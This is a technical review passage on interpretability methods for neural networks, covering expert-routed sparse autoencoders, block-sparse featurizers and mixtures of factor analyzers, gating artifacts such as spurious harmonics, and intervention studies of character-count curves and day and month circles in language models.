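Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, used a model's own router to organize a sparse decomposition. They gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 latents, used only when the router selected that expert. If expert identity carries useful information, this should reconstruct the experts' outputs better than a decomposition that ignores expert identity.

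| Which dictionary handles an expert's output | Latents in total | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 65,536 | 0.518 |
| One for each rank in the router's ordering, with 8,192 latents each | 65,536 | 0.481 |
| One for each rank, with 512 latents each | 4,096 | 0.458 |
| An expert's dictionary, reassigned at random for each text sequence | 65,536 | 0.387 |

Every arrangement selected up to 32 latents per token. Random reassignment kept the number and size of the dictionaries but broke their link to particular experts. The correct assignment did better in each of three seeds, and also when the dictionaries predicted an expert's output from its input.

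Bistras and Johnson point out that part of the advantage comes from the dimensions of the experts' outputs. Each expert's output lies in a space of at most 704 dimensions out of 2,816, so knowing the expert narrows down the output before any training. Experts with random weights would also have outputs in different spaces and might show a similar advantage. The study shows that expert identity is useful for reconstruction, but Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the latents are interpretable or whether the replacement preserves the model's behaviour.

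*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) goes further and builds separation into the language model. Each expert reads the whole activation but writes only to its own entries of the output. This design forces the measured overlap between experts' outputs to be exactly zero, so the measurement is as uninformative as the zero co-activation in a Switch SAE.

Their test with known causes is more useful. Each example came from one of 32 hidden causes, and the models had to infer the cause from a noisy pattern to predict another. In both the new design and a standard mixture of experts, the selected experts carried about 3.0 nats of information about the cause, close to the maximum of 3.47 for equally common causes. The two designs predicted equally well, but disabling one expert's output entries in the new design affected fewer causes than disabling a slice of the same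 size in the standard one. A router can therefore sort inputs correctly while the experts' outputs still mix the causes.

### Controls for a claim of modularity

Researchers who claim that routing has revealed meaningful modules need a baseline for what routing would produce without learning. They can use a frozen random router, which is still a linear map and so still tends to send similar activations to similar experts. Retraining a large model around such a router takes a lot of compute, but researchers can apply a random matrix to activations they have already recorded and measure how well its choices match the same topics or operations. They should adjust the random router's scores so that it uses its experts about as evenly as the learned router does.

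Assigning each token to an expert at random removes every relation between activations and experts, including the one the bound guarantees, so beating this baseline shows only that the router responds to its input. Permuting expert identities between text sequences, as Bistras and Johnson did, tests whether an expert has a stable role across texts.

Repeating training with different seeds shows whether a division is typical or specific to one initialization. This control is the hardest to apply to large language models, because developers usually release only one training run. Studying several models partly substitutes for it, but doesn't separate the effects of seed, data and design.

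| Study | Baseline for routing or expert roles | Repetition | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithline and Mascioli | Frozen random router; simulated random routing | 5 seeds | Disabled layers and experts |
| Bistras and Johnson | Expert identities permuted between texts | 3 seeds of the dictionaries, 1 model | None |
| Mankash and colleagues | Standard mixture of experts | 2 seeds | Disabled parts of the output |
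| Ternovtsii and Bilak | Random experts blocked | 2 types of router | Blocked, steered and rewrote experts |
| Lasy and colleagues | Calculated value for random assignment | 2 models | None on the model's output |
| Ye and colleagues | The part of the activation that the router ignores | 6 models for routing, 1 for the grouping test | None on the model's output |

Only Smithline and Mascioli trained models with a frozen random router, and those models had one layer. So for large language models, the evidence that experts carry information is stronger than the evidence that learned routing created meaningful divisions.

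Another option is to use data for which the right division is known. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses text from clearly separable domains and a reference router that assigns experts by domain and separately handles tokens that occur in every domain. Researchers can then measure how closely a learned router matches the reference. The reference router outperformed every learned method tested, so a router may not learn the most useful groups even when the data have an obvious division.

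## Methods that select whole regions or blocks

Several recent methods replace single directions with multidimensional parts, so that one part can hold a whole circle or curved surface and researchers no longer need to reassemble the shape from many latents. But the methods' selection rules still affect which shapes they recover and what those shapes look like.

### Dividing activation space into regions

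Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. MFA assumes that each activation came from exactly one of K regions. If it came from region k, it has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are the few directions in which the region mainly varies, z gives the position along those directions, and ε is noise.

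To decompose a new activation, MFA calculates the probability Rₖ(x) that it came from region k. These probabilities, called responsibilities, sum to 1 and act as the gate:

x̂ = Σₖ Rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ)

where ẑₖ is the estimated position within region k. The gate changes smoothly but is often close to all or nothing. Take two equally common regions on a line, with centres at 0 and 4 and a variance of 1. A point at 2 has a responsibility of 0.5 for each, but a point at 1 already has 0.98 for the nearer one.

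Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme, such as films. In Gemma, regions became narrower as their number grew, while in Llama most stayed broad even with 32,000. How narrow the regions are therefore depends partly on a number the researchers choose. The difference between the two models is more informative, because the method and settings were the same for both.

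Training starts from k-means centres, so the earlier warnings about clustering apply. A region's boundary does not show that the activations have a gap there. The researchers found that several neighbouring regions often cover one broader concept, such as emotions, which is tiling at a larger scale. They also had a language model label the regions and their directions, and checked its labels against those of graduate students. Both people and the language model rarely chose "no pattern". Without labels for random sets of texts, we can't tell whether the regions are coherent or the labellers tend to find a pattern in anything.

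### Selecting blocks

Fel and colleagues start from a different assumption, that an activation is a sum of points from several shapes. They also assume that each shape lies in its own flat subspace with b dimensions. Suppose that each subspace is in use with probability π, that its coordinates are then spread evenly over a ball with volume V, and that the noise has variance σ². The most probable code minimizes

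½‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

The penalty depends on how many blocks are active, but not on how many directions a block uses or how far the point is from the centre. In an ordinary SAE, every active latent adds to the penalty, so tiling a circle incurs a lower penalty than spanning it. A block that spans the whole circle adds to the penalty only once, which removes the incentive to tile.

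Finding the best code exactly takes too long, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- **Vanilla:** a learned linear encoder computes the scores, and the gate keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
- **Grassmannian:** the gate is the same, but the encoder reuses the decoder's directions, which must be perpendicular within each block.
- **Group lasso:** each block has a threshold θ, and the gate multiplies the block's scores by 1 − θ/‖z‖, or by 0 if that is negative. With θ = 1, the scores (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2), and any block with a norm below 1 turns off.

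All three gates use only the norm, because any plane can be described by many pairs of axes and the choice of axes should not affect whether its block is on.

Francel's SMixAE (2026) combines blocks with experts. As Fel and colleagues describe it, each expert passes its scores through a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, and then compresses the results to a few coordinates. The gate keeps the experts whose coordinates have the largest norms across a batch of activations.

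### A test with known shapes

Fel and colleagues compared these methods on artificial data with 128 known shapes in 128 dimensions. Half were straight segments, and half were other curves and surfaces, such as circles, discs, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted when the shape was present, and measured how well that block alone reconstructed the shape's contribution. The score is an average R², the share of variance explained. For the SAE, they used as many latents as the shape's subspace has dimensions.

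| Method | Original R² | R² after changes |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| Reconstruction from the true active subspaces | 0.99 | |

MFA scores badly because it treats the four shapes in a data point as alternatives. Suppose an activation is a + b, where a and b have length 1 and lie in two perpendicular planes. If MFA has one region for each plane, both centred at the origin, its reconstruction is at best

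ra + (1 − r)b

The correct answer needs a weight of 1 on both contributions, but the weights must sum to 1. The best choice, r = 0.5, leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained. With four perpendicular contributions of equal length, the best weights are a quarter each, which leave (3/4)², or 56%, unexplained. MFA's overall R² in the test levelled off near 0.47, close to the 0.44 that this calculation predicts. A separate region for each combination would avoid the problem, but covering every choice of four shapes out of 128 would take about 10.7 million regions.

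Fel and colleagues repaired MFA by keeping the directions it had learned but no longer using the responsibilities. For each activation, they selected several of the best-fitting subspaces and fitted their coordinates jointly, sometimes with brief further training. This raised R² from 0.38 to 0.88. MFA had therefore learned useful subspaces, and its original R² was low because of the responsibilities. The researchers call the repair a heuristic because it contradicts MFA's assumption that each activation comes from one region.

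Fel and colleagues modified SMixAE by removing the leaky ReLU and selecting blocks separately for each activation instead of across a batch. Removing the leaky ReLU lets a block cover every direction in its subspace equally well. Selecting blocks per activation suits this test particularly well because every data point contains exactly four shapes. Selecting across a batch would have more of an advantage if the number varied, as it presumably does in a language model. They report only the combined effect of the two changes.

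### What the test assumes

The artificial data follow the block method's assumptions. The shapes combine by addition, each lies in a flat subspace with at most three dimensions, and they occur independently. All have the same average size, and there is no noise. The researchers also chose each method's best settings from a range. For the vanilla version, these were blocks of four dimensions with four active at a time, which matches the true number of shapes.

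The test therefore shows that block methods can recover sums of shapes when such sums exist. Fel and colleagues only hypothesize that a network's activations are sums of shapes, and the test doesn't establish this. They expect blocks to be a poor match for language or video, where the order of events matters.

We would also need data that follow MFA's assumptions to know how each method fails when its assumption is wrong. If each activation came from one region with a distant centre and ten local directions, MFA would describe it correctly. A block has no centre of its own, so it would need an eleventh dimension to represent the region's centre, and two regions in the same subspace could end up in one block.

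### How a gate can add harmonics to a circle

Even when a block finds a real circle, its gate can add detail that isn't in the activations. Researchers often describe a response to an angle θ, such as the orientation of a curve in an image, as a sum of harmonics. The first harmonic completes one cycle as θ makes a full turn, the second completes two, and so on. If a block's response contains a strong second harmonic, the block seems to encode something that repeats every 180°.

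A gate can produce this pattern from a signal that has only a first harmonic. Take the response cos θ and set its negative half to zero, as ReLU does. The result is

1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

A wave with amplitude A has a variance of A²/2, so the first harmonic has a variance of 0.125 and the second has 0.0225. The total variance is 0.1487, so the first harmonic accounts for 84% of it and the second for 15%, although nothing in the original signal repeated every 180°.

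Block gates usually keep or remove a whole point, so they don't cut off each coordinate at zero. But a block can still lose part of a circle if other blocks have larger norms at some orientations. The table gives the share of variance in each harmonic when a gate leaves the signal unchanged over one continuous range of angles and sets it to zero elsewhere.

| Original signal | Angles at which it stays on | First | Second | Third |
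|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Half | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| Cosine | A quarter | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| Circle | All | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Circle | Three quarters | 84% | 8% | 4% |
| Circle | Half | 63% | 28% | 0% |

A researcher who finds higher harmonics in a block therefore first needs to check whether the block is on at every angle.

### The null test for curve detectors

Fel and colleagues found such harmonics in InceptionV1. They gave one block 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs, and showed the network synthetic curves at 1,800 orientations. The first three harmonics accounted for 58.9%, 18.3% and 12.0% of the variance in the block's output. They think the second harmonic explains why some of the curve-detecting neurons found in earlier work respond the same way to a curve rotated by 180°.

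To check whether the method had created these harmonics, they kept only the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of the same total variance. They then passed the result through the same trained block.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response, before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Block's output | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
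| First harmonic only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Because this block was on at every orientation, its output was a linear function of its input. A linear function can't turn a first harmonic into a second, so the gate can't be the source of the harmonics, and the row without noise confirms this. The network's response also contained more of the second and third harmonics than the block's output did.

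The row with noise is a weaker test than the large difference suggests. Noise that is independent at each orientation spreads evenly over about 900 harmonics, so each harmonic receives only about 0.04% when 34.4% of the variance is spread this way. But a network's response normally changes smoothly as a curve turns, and any smooth response has most of its variance in the lowest harmonics. The comparison therefore shows that the response is smooth, but it doesn't show that the network has a special code for orientations that repeat every 180° or 120°.

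Ordinary curve detectors could produce similar numbers. InceptionV1's neurons use ReLU, so they act as gates too. Suppose each neuron responds to a 90° range of orientations with max(cos(θ − φ) − 0.71, 0), where φ is its preferred orientation, and the preferred orientations are evenly spaced. The population then has 46%, 32%, 16% and 5% of its variance in the first four harmonics, fairly close to the network's measured response. The harmonics would be real properties of the activations, but they could be a by-product of narrow tuning. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe them as symmetries that the model has learned, which requires further evidence.

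The null also does not test the effect of training the block, because the noise went through a block already trained on real activations. Researchers could instead train new blocks on random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, search them for the most curve-like block in the same way, and measure its harmonics. They could also repeat the procedure on an InceptionV1 with random weights. Its response to a turning curve would probably be smooth too, so this would show how much of the pattern depends on InceptionV1's training.

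The result may not apply to other blocks either. In DINOv3, an image model, the researchers used thousands of blocks with at most 64 on at a time, so most blocks are off for most image patches. Any harmonics in these blocks would need a separate test.

### Blocks for lighting and other visual concepts

To compare blocks in DINOv3 with a variable they controlled, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects while moving the sun, then ranked the blocks by how closely they followed the lighting. One block's norm tracked the amount of sunlight on the object at every elevation of the sun, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Both responded the same way to all twelve objects.

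The renderer's settings are independent of the gate, so the gate is a poor explanation for this match. Choosing the best of thousands of blocks makes some match likely by chance, but agreement across twelve objects is less likely to arise that way. The match is weaker evidence that the model learned to represent brightness, because even a network with random weights might preserve such a simple image property well enough for a block to capture it.

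They also report that blocks respond more smoothly across an image than single latents do. With 64 active, the maps were about five times smoother for blocks of four dimensions. Part of this difference may come from combining several scores into a norm. For independent Gaussian noise, the norm of four scores varies about half as much, relative to its mean, as the absolute value of one score. Taking norms over random groups of four SAE latents would be a fairer comparison.

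### Shapes split between two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram studied how reliably the Grassmannian version recovers shapes. They used similar artificial data, again with 128 shapes and four in each sample, and trained an SAE of the same size for comparison. The blocks' R² averaged 0.77, below the 0.93 to 0.97 in the original test. The gap may come from different settings, since the original figures are for the best configuration of each method.

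They then trained ten versions with different random seeds. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always fitted into one block, while other shapes were recovered better with some seeds than others. Shapes that needed more than one block to reach an R² of 0.8 usually needed two. Every shape fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none was inherently too difficult to capture in one block.

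The split also occurred when shapes appeared independently, so correlations between shapes did not cause it. Increasing the number of blocks from 128 to 256 or 512 didn't prevent it. Allowing more active blocks made it worse, and with eight active instead of four, every shape was split.

The two blocks usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the same shape at about the same time, became more similar at first, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. The researchers suggest that each block learns most from the samples on which it is active, which strengthens the differences between the two. They say they don't fully understand the process, since the two blocks would reconstruct the shape best by firing together, though the limit on active blocks discourages this.

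A split can make a continuous shape look like separate categories. Suppose one block holds the horizontal position on a circle and another holds the vertical position, and only one can be on at a time. The horizontal block is then on only when its value is above 0.71 or below −0.71. A plot of each block would show two clumps with a gap between them. A researcher could reasonably report two pairs of opposites, although the original data have no gaps. The real pairs were sometimes on together, more often than chance would predict, so their gaps would be less clean.

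Comparing runs with different seeds can expose this error. The blocks from two runs matched almost one to one, except for the shapes that tended to split, so a block without a match in the other run may hold only part of a shape. Agreement between seeds can't confirm a shape, because clusters can be stable without being real, as earlier sections described.

To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram introduced a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. After a warm-up period, it works as follows for each activation:

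1. Consider the blocks in order of their norms, largest first.
2. Skip a block if its directions overlap noticeably with those of a block already selected, and record a win for the selected block.
3. Stop when k blocks are selected.
4. If the overlap between two blocks later becomes large, always exclude the one with fewer wins whenever they compete.

If two blocks share a shape, the rule selects only one of them at a time. Each then has to learn the whole shape to reconstruct it alone, which increases their overlap until one is never selected again. On data with correlated shapes, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 77% to 90%.

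The rule introduces its own bias by preventing blocks with similar directions from being on together, even if the base model uses two overlapping concepts at once. Mutual exclusion between such blocks would then be an artifact, as it is between experts in a Switch SAE. Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the overlap thresholds by looking at blocks trained on this kind of artificial data, so other data may need different thresholds.

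### Unrelated features merged into one block

Blocks can also merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found cases where a three-dimensional block contained three separate one-dimensional features. If these features rarely occur together, the block's plot has three arms, which a reader could mistake for three variants of one concept.

They tried to prevent merging by offering 128 blocks with one dimension, 38 with two and 90 with three. Selection by norm favoured the largest blocks, while dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured the smallest. Neither rule is neutral, even when the scores are random. If every score is independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, a one-dimensional block has a norm above 2 about 5% of the time, and a three-dimensional block does so 26% of the time. After the division, the three-dimensional block exceeds 2 only 0.7% of the time, because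 averaging over several scores makes extreme values rarer.

Two further attempts, a penalty on block size and a threshold in place of TopK, also failed. The researchers calculated that a correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks. But once a feature settled in a block early in training, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time. The size of the block that holds a feature can therefore depend on early training rather than on the feature's real dimension.

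A different kind of merging appeared in a comparison of two models with a crosscoder, which computes one shared code from the activations of both models and uses a separate decoder for each. In an artificial test, 64 features occurred in both models, 32 only in model A and 32 only in model B. The crosscoder often put a feature from A and an unrelated feature from B into the same block.

This would be difficult with single latents, because both decoders multiply the same number, so the two features would always have to occur together at the same strength. In a block with three coordinates, A's decoder can use the first coordinate and B's can use the second. The block then looks like a concept that both models share, although the two features are unrelated.

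Reserving some blocks for each model made these collisions much rarer. Jerpelea and Ananthram applied this design to DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. The resulting decomposition recovered 82% of the blocks that a separate decomposition had found in DINOv3, but only 53% of those in CLIP. The pool reserved for DINOv3 held 73% of the recovered DINOv3 blocks, while the shared pool held 62% of the recovered CLIP blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual features are mostly a subset of DINOv3's or just harder to recover.

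Splitting also occurred in these real models. When the researchers disabled blocks to test their effects on labelled images, they found most features spread over several blocks and had to disable many at once.

### Grouping latents after training

Researchers can also train an ordinary SAE and search for groups of latents afterwards, as in the earlier work on regrouping circles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* recommends grouping latents by firing patterns, because latents that span one manifold may be perpendicular to each other, which makes their directions a poor guide. But firing patterns also reflect which concepts occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram measured this effect by running the same methods on data with independent and correlated shapes.

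| Method | R², independent shapes | R², correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With independent shapes, grouping closed more than half of the gap between single latents and blocks. With correlated shapes, ValuePCA lost most of its benefit. Partial correlation, which measures how two latents are related when the others are held fixed, lost much less. This supports using conditional measures such as Ising couplings, although Jerpelea and Ananthram report that neither correlations nor Ising-style couplings worked well on their SAEs for real vision models.

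The block method's score didn't change, because it groups directions by how well they reconstruct activations together and never uses a table of co-activations. This is an advantage over grouping latents afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the splitting described above, which was about as common with correlated shapes as with independent ones.

### Other ways to form a group

Later methods try to make each block match one concept more closely. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) lets the number of dimensions vary between blocks. The gate keeps the blocks that respond most strongly, and a penalty on the total strength of each block's directions removes the directions that block doesn't need. The number of blocks of each size therefore doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

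In the language model Mistral-7B, the main group for months contained all twelve in calendar order around a ring. As with the days of the week, this order is very unlikely to be accidental. The ring also appeared in plots of the activations made without the method. However, more than one group represented the months. The researchers selected eight groups that responded to month names, and the two main ones accounted for 67% of the total strength on these words. In an ordinary SAE, the twelve main latents accounted for 28%.

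In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) use labels to decide what belongs together. They train blocks in DINOv3 to respond to objects outlined in photographs. In blinded reviews by a language model, the blocks scored 93.4% for coherence, compared with 67.9% for a vanilla block method trained with the same object losses but without GGF's new initialization and adaptive weights.

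Since training rewards blocks for matching the labels, a high score on labelled objects is weak evidence of how the model itself divides its concepts. A more informative test used categories whose labels had been left out of training, with a single block chosen for each category. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, these blocks detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2% for the other method. The improvement therefore extended beyond the labelled categories, but it was much smaller than the difference in coherence.

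Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, avoid sharp gates. Each latent multiplies two linear scores,

f(x) = (l · x)(r · x)

where l and r are learned directions. The latent has no threshold at which it suddenly turns off, so it can't leave a gap in a circle. One of the shapes that the researchers found was a circle for the first digits of years.

But the multiplication brings another built-in shape. If both scores equal cos θ, the latent's value is

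cos² θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ

so a signal with only a first harmonic becomes one with only a second. Combinations of these latents also always describe quadratic surfaces, which include circles and cones. A shape is more convincing if both a bilinear autoencoder and a block method find it, because one has no gate and the other doesn't multiply its scores.

### Whether concepts really have two to four dimensions

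Fel and colleagues conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are on average two- to four-dimensional. They gave blocks up to 32 dimensions in some runs and measured how many the blocks used. Their measure, stable rank, is usually defined as the total variance in a block divided by the variance in its strongest direction. Its average stayed between two and four even when blocks had 16 dimensions available.

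This number depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Suppose a block's strongest direction has a variance of 1 and each of the other 15 has a variance of 0.15. The stable rank is 3.25. Effective rank, which measures how evenly the variance is spread and gives weaker directions more weight, is about 12. Fel and colleagues also report effective rank as a share of the available dimensions. With 16-dimensional blocks, it was about 60% to 66% for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, or roughly ten dimensions, and 17% for the group lasso, or fewer than three. The blocks have a few strong directions, but those in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions also use many weaker ones.

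Stable rank also differs from the dimension of the manifold itself. Dalili and Mahdavi distinguish a manifold's own dimension from that of the flat subspace containing it, which can be larger. In the curve block from InceptionV1, for example, the manifold is one-dimensional because orientation is a single variable, but its first three harmonics alone occupy six dimensions, so the subspace has at least six. If the variance of the first harmonic is split equally between its two directions, each has about 29% of the total, and the stable rank is 3.4.

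The second piece of evidence is description length, measured in bits per activation. Blocks save bits because the code lists the active blocks rather than each active direction. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while an SAE with the same number of directions would need about 497 bits to choose 48 latents out of 24,576. Larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates, so the best block size balances those extra bits against the bits saved on selection.

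The shortest description came from blocks of two to four dimensions for the Grassmannian version and one to three for the vanilla version, while the group lasso favoured larger blocks. The best size also fell as Fel and colleagues added more blocks. If the best size depended only on the base model, it should not change with the method or the number of blocks. They say that the minima in description length are shallow and that only the general direction of the result is reliable.

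Splitting and merging affect both measurements. A six-dimensional concept split between two blocks could appear as two three-dimensional concepts, and three unrelated one-dimensional features merged into one block could appear as a single three-dimensional concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw both errors in artificial data, where the true dimensions were known. Nobody knows how often these errors occur in DINOv3, or whether they cancel out on average.

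The measurements also lack a matched null baseline. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a block fitted to random vectors with the same covariance might also have a few strong directions and many weak ones. Training the same blocks on such vectors would show what stable rank and best block size to expect when the data contain no concepts. Testing the method on artificial shapes with a wide range of dimensions would show whether it can recover an average dimension of one or eight when that is correct.

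The evidence does support the more limited conclusion that, in DINOv3's final layer, blocks with a few dimensions describe the activations more compactly than single directions do, and that most of the blocks vary in more than one direction. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that the range of two to four dimensions may come from the three-dimensional scenes in the images, but they say that it is not a final answer. All these figures come from one image model, so we can't infer from them how many dimensions concepts have in a language model.

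## Shapes confirmed by intervening on the model

Some shapes that researchers first saw through a decomposition do affect the base model's output. The evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change an activation partway through the computation, let the model continue, and compare its output with the original. The best-studied cases are a curve that represents the number of characters in a line of text, and the circles for days and months.

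### A curve for counting characters

Many texts have lines of limited width, so a language model has to predict where each line ends. It receives only tokens, with no direct information about their length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten, including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line.

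In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, the researchers found ten that each respond to a range of character counts. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. This is tiling, which the sparsity of the code encourages. To see the shape without the latents, the researchers averaged the model's activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. Reconstructions from the ten latents follow the curve closely but have slight kinks near the latents' directions. The averages involve no gate, so the decomposition cannot have created the curve, though it may have created the kinks and the division into ten ranges.

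Gurnee and colleagues then removed the curve's main dimensions from the activations, using random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. Removing the curve's dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. In a more precise test, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. This changed the model's line-break prediction, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

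These two experiments show that the six dimensions carry the count. The model's attention heads give better evidence that it uses the arrangement of the curve. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which has its own curve. In the ordinary activations, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The weights of certain heads rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produces almost no such alignment. The researchers had not used these weights to find the curves, so the alignment is independent evidence. After finding one such head, they correctly predicted that there would be others.

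The ripples in the curve are weaker evidence of learned structure. The researchers simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its six closest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve, so ripples can arise whenever many distinguishable values have to fit into a few dimensions. This may also explain some of the harmonics in InceptionV1's curve-orientation block.

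Others have since looked for the curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes SAE latents that also peak at particular positions in a line, and notes that automatic labels often miss their role in counting. The results for a simple helix, an idealized version of the curve, are less clear. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing the helix at layer 5 of another model had little effect on line breaks at the narrower widths, though errors rose as lines got wider. The helix fitted the activations poorly over counts from 20 to 300 (R² = 0.18). A version of the model trained to match the helix fitted it better (R² = 0.34) but misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for a version trained on the task itself. This is evidence against the simple helix, but not against the six-dimensional curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

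### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, a paper first posted in 2024, searched for shapes in SAEs without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. Their method has three steps:

1. Group latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only the latents in one group.
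3. Plot the result in two dimensions at a time and test whether the shape reduces to simpler features.

A shape is reducible if some rotation splits it into two independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. The researchers test for independence by rotating the plot to find the angle at which its two axes share the least information. They test for separate parts by finding the narrow straight band that contains the most points. A ring should count as irreducible on both tests, because its axes depend on each other at every angle and no narrow band contains most of its points.

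In GPT-2 small, they found rings for days, months and years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combination of the two tests. Combining the tests differently moved the months to 105th. The tests therefore narrow the search, but many groups without a known meaning score just as well, and the researchers don't know whether these are uninterpreted features or false positives.

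To test whether models use the rings, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. GPT-2 also has the rings, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, which is close to guessing. So a model can have a well-ordered shape without being able to use it for a task that seems to require it.

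For the two more capable models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the activation of the named day onto a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position on that circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about the other day. The circle intervention usually worked better than replacing the five main dimensions of variation, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the five-dimensional version left the rest of the activation unchanged, where information about the original day could remain.

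The probe could also have imposed some of the circle. Seven days differ from one another in at most six dimensions, and the probe could use five. If those five encode only the day, a probe fitted to a circle with the days in random order would still explain 5/6 (83%) of that circle's variance on average. In a plane fixed beforehand, it would explain 2/6 (33%) on average. The experiment that uses the plane found by clustering SAE latents is therefore more convincing, because the researchers found that plane without using the names of the days.

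That plane came from layer 8 of Mistral. Moving the activation within it made the model favour the new answer over the original by 2.01 on its internal score, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained directly on the questions. At layer 6, the SAE plane gave the new answer a lead of 2.32, while the layer-8 probe had almost no effect. So a shape that researchers first found through a sparse decomposition changed which answer the model favoured, and it transferred to layer 6 better than the probe trained on the task.

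### What later studies changed

The interventions show that the model gets the day from this plane, but not that it adds days by moving around the ring. Llama-3.1-8B appears instead to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, with 28 neurons computing the sum (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). To find the month six months after August, the model would in effect add 8 and 6 to get 14, which corresponds to February. A half-turn around a ring of twelve months also leads from August to February. Either method would give the correct new answer if an intervention replaced August with another month, so this kind of intervention cannot distinguish them.

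It is also unclear whether the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues plotted activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and found them shifted towards the neighbouring day. But a mixture of the Sunday and Monday activations would also lie between the two. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested how sensitive the model is to changes at different points and how often activations fall between the days. It found little evidence that the arcs between days represent meaningful intermediate states and favours seven separate spokes arranged in a circle.

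An earlier experiment by Engels and colleagues also fits this view. They moved activations to a grid of points in the plane, at many angles and distances from the centre, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This result would follow from either a continuous ring or seven spokes.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested what happens between the days more directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each day, month, letter or age and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a similar curve through the model's normal output probabilities. Then they moved activations from one value to another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve.

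They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a sequence of normal outputs, searched for activations that would produce them, and measured how closely those activations followed the activation curve.

| | Departure from normal outputs, curve | Departure, straight line | Match of the recovered path to the curve (R²) | Match of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
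| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

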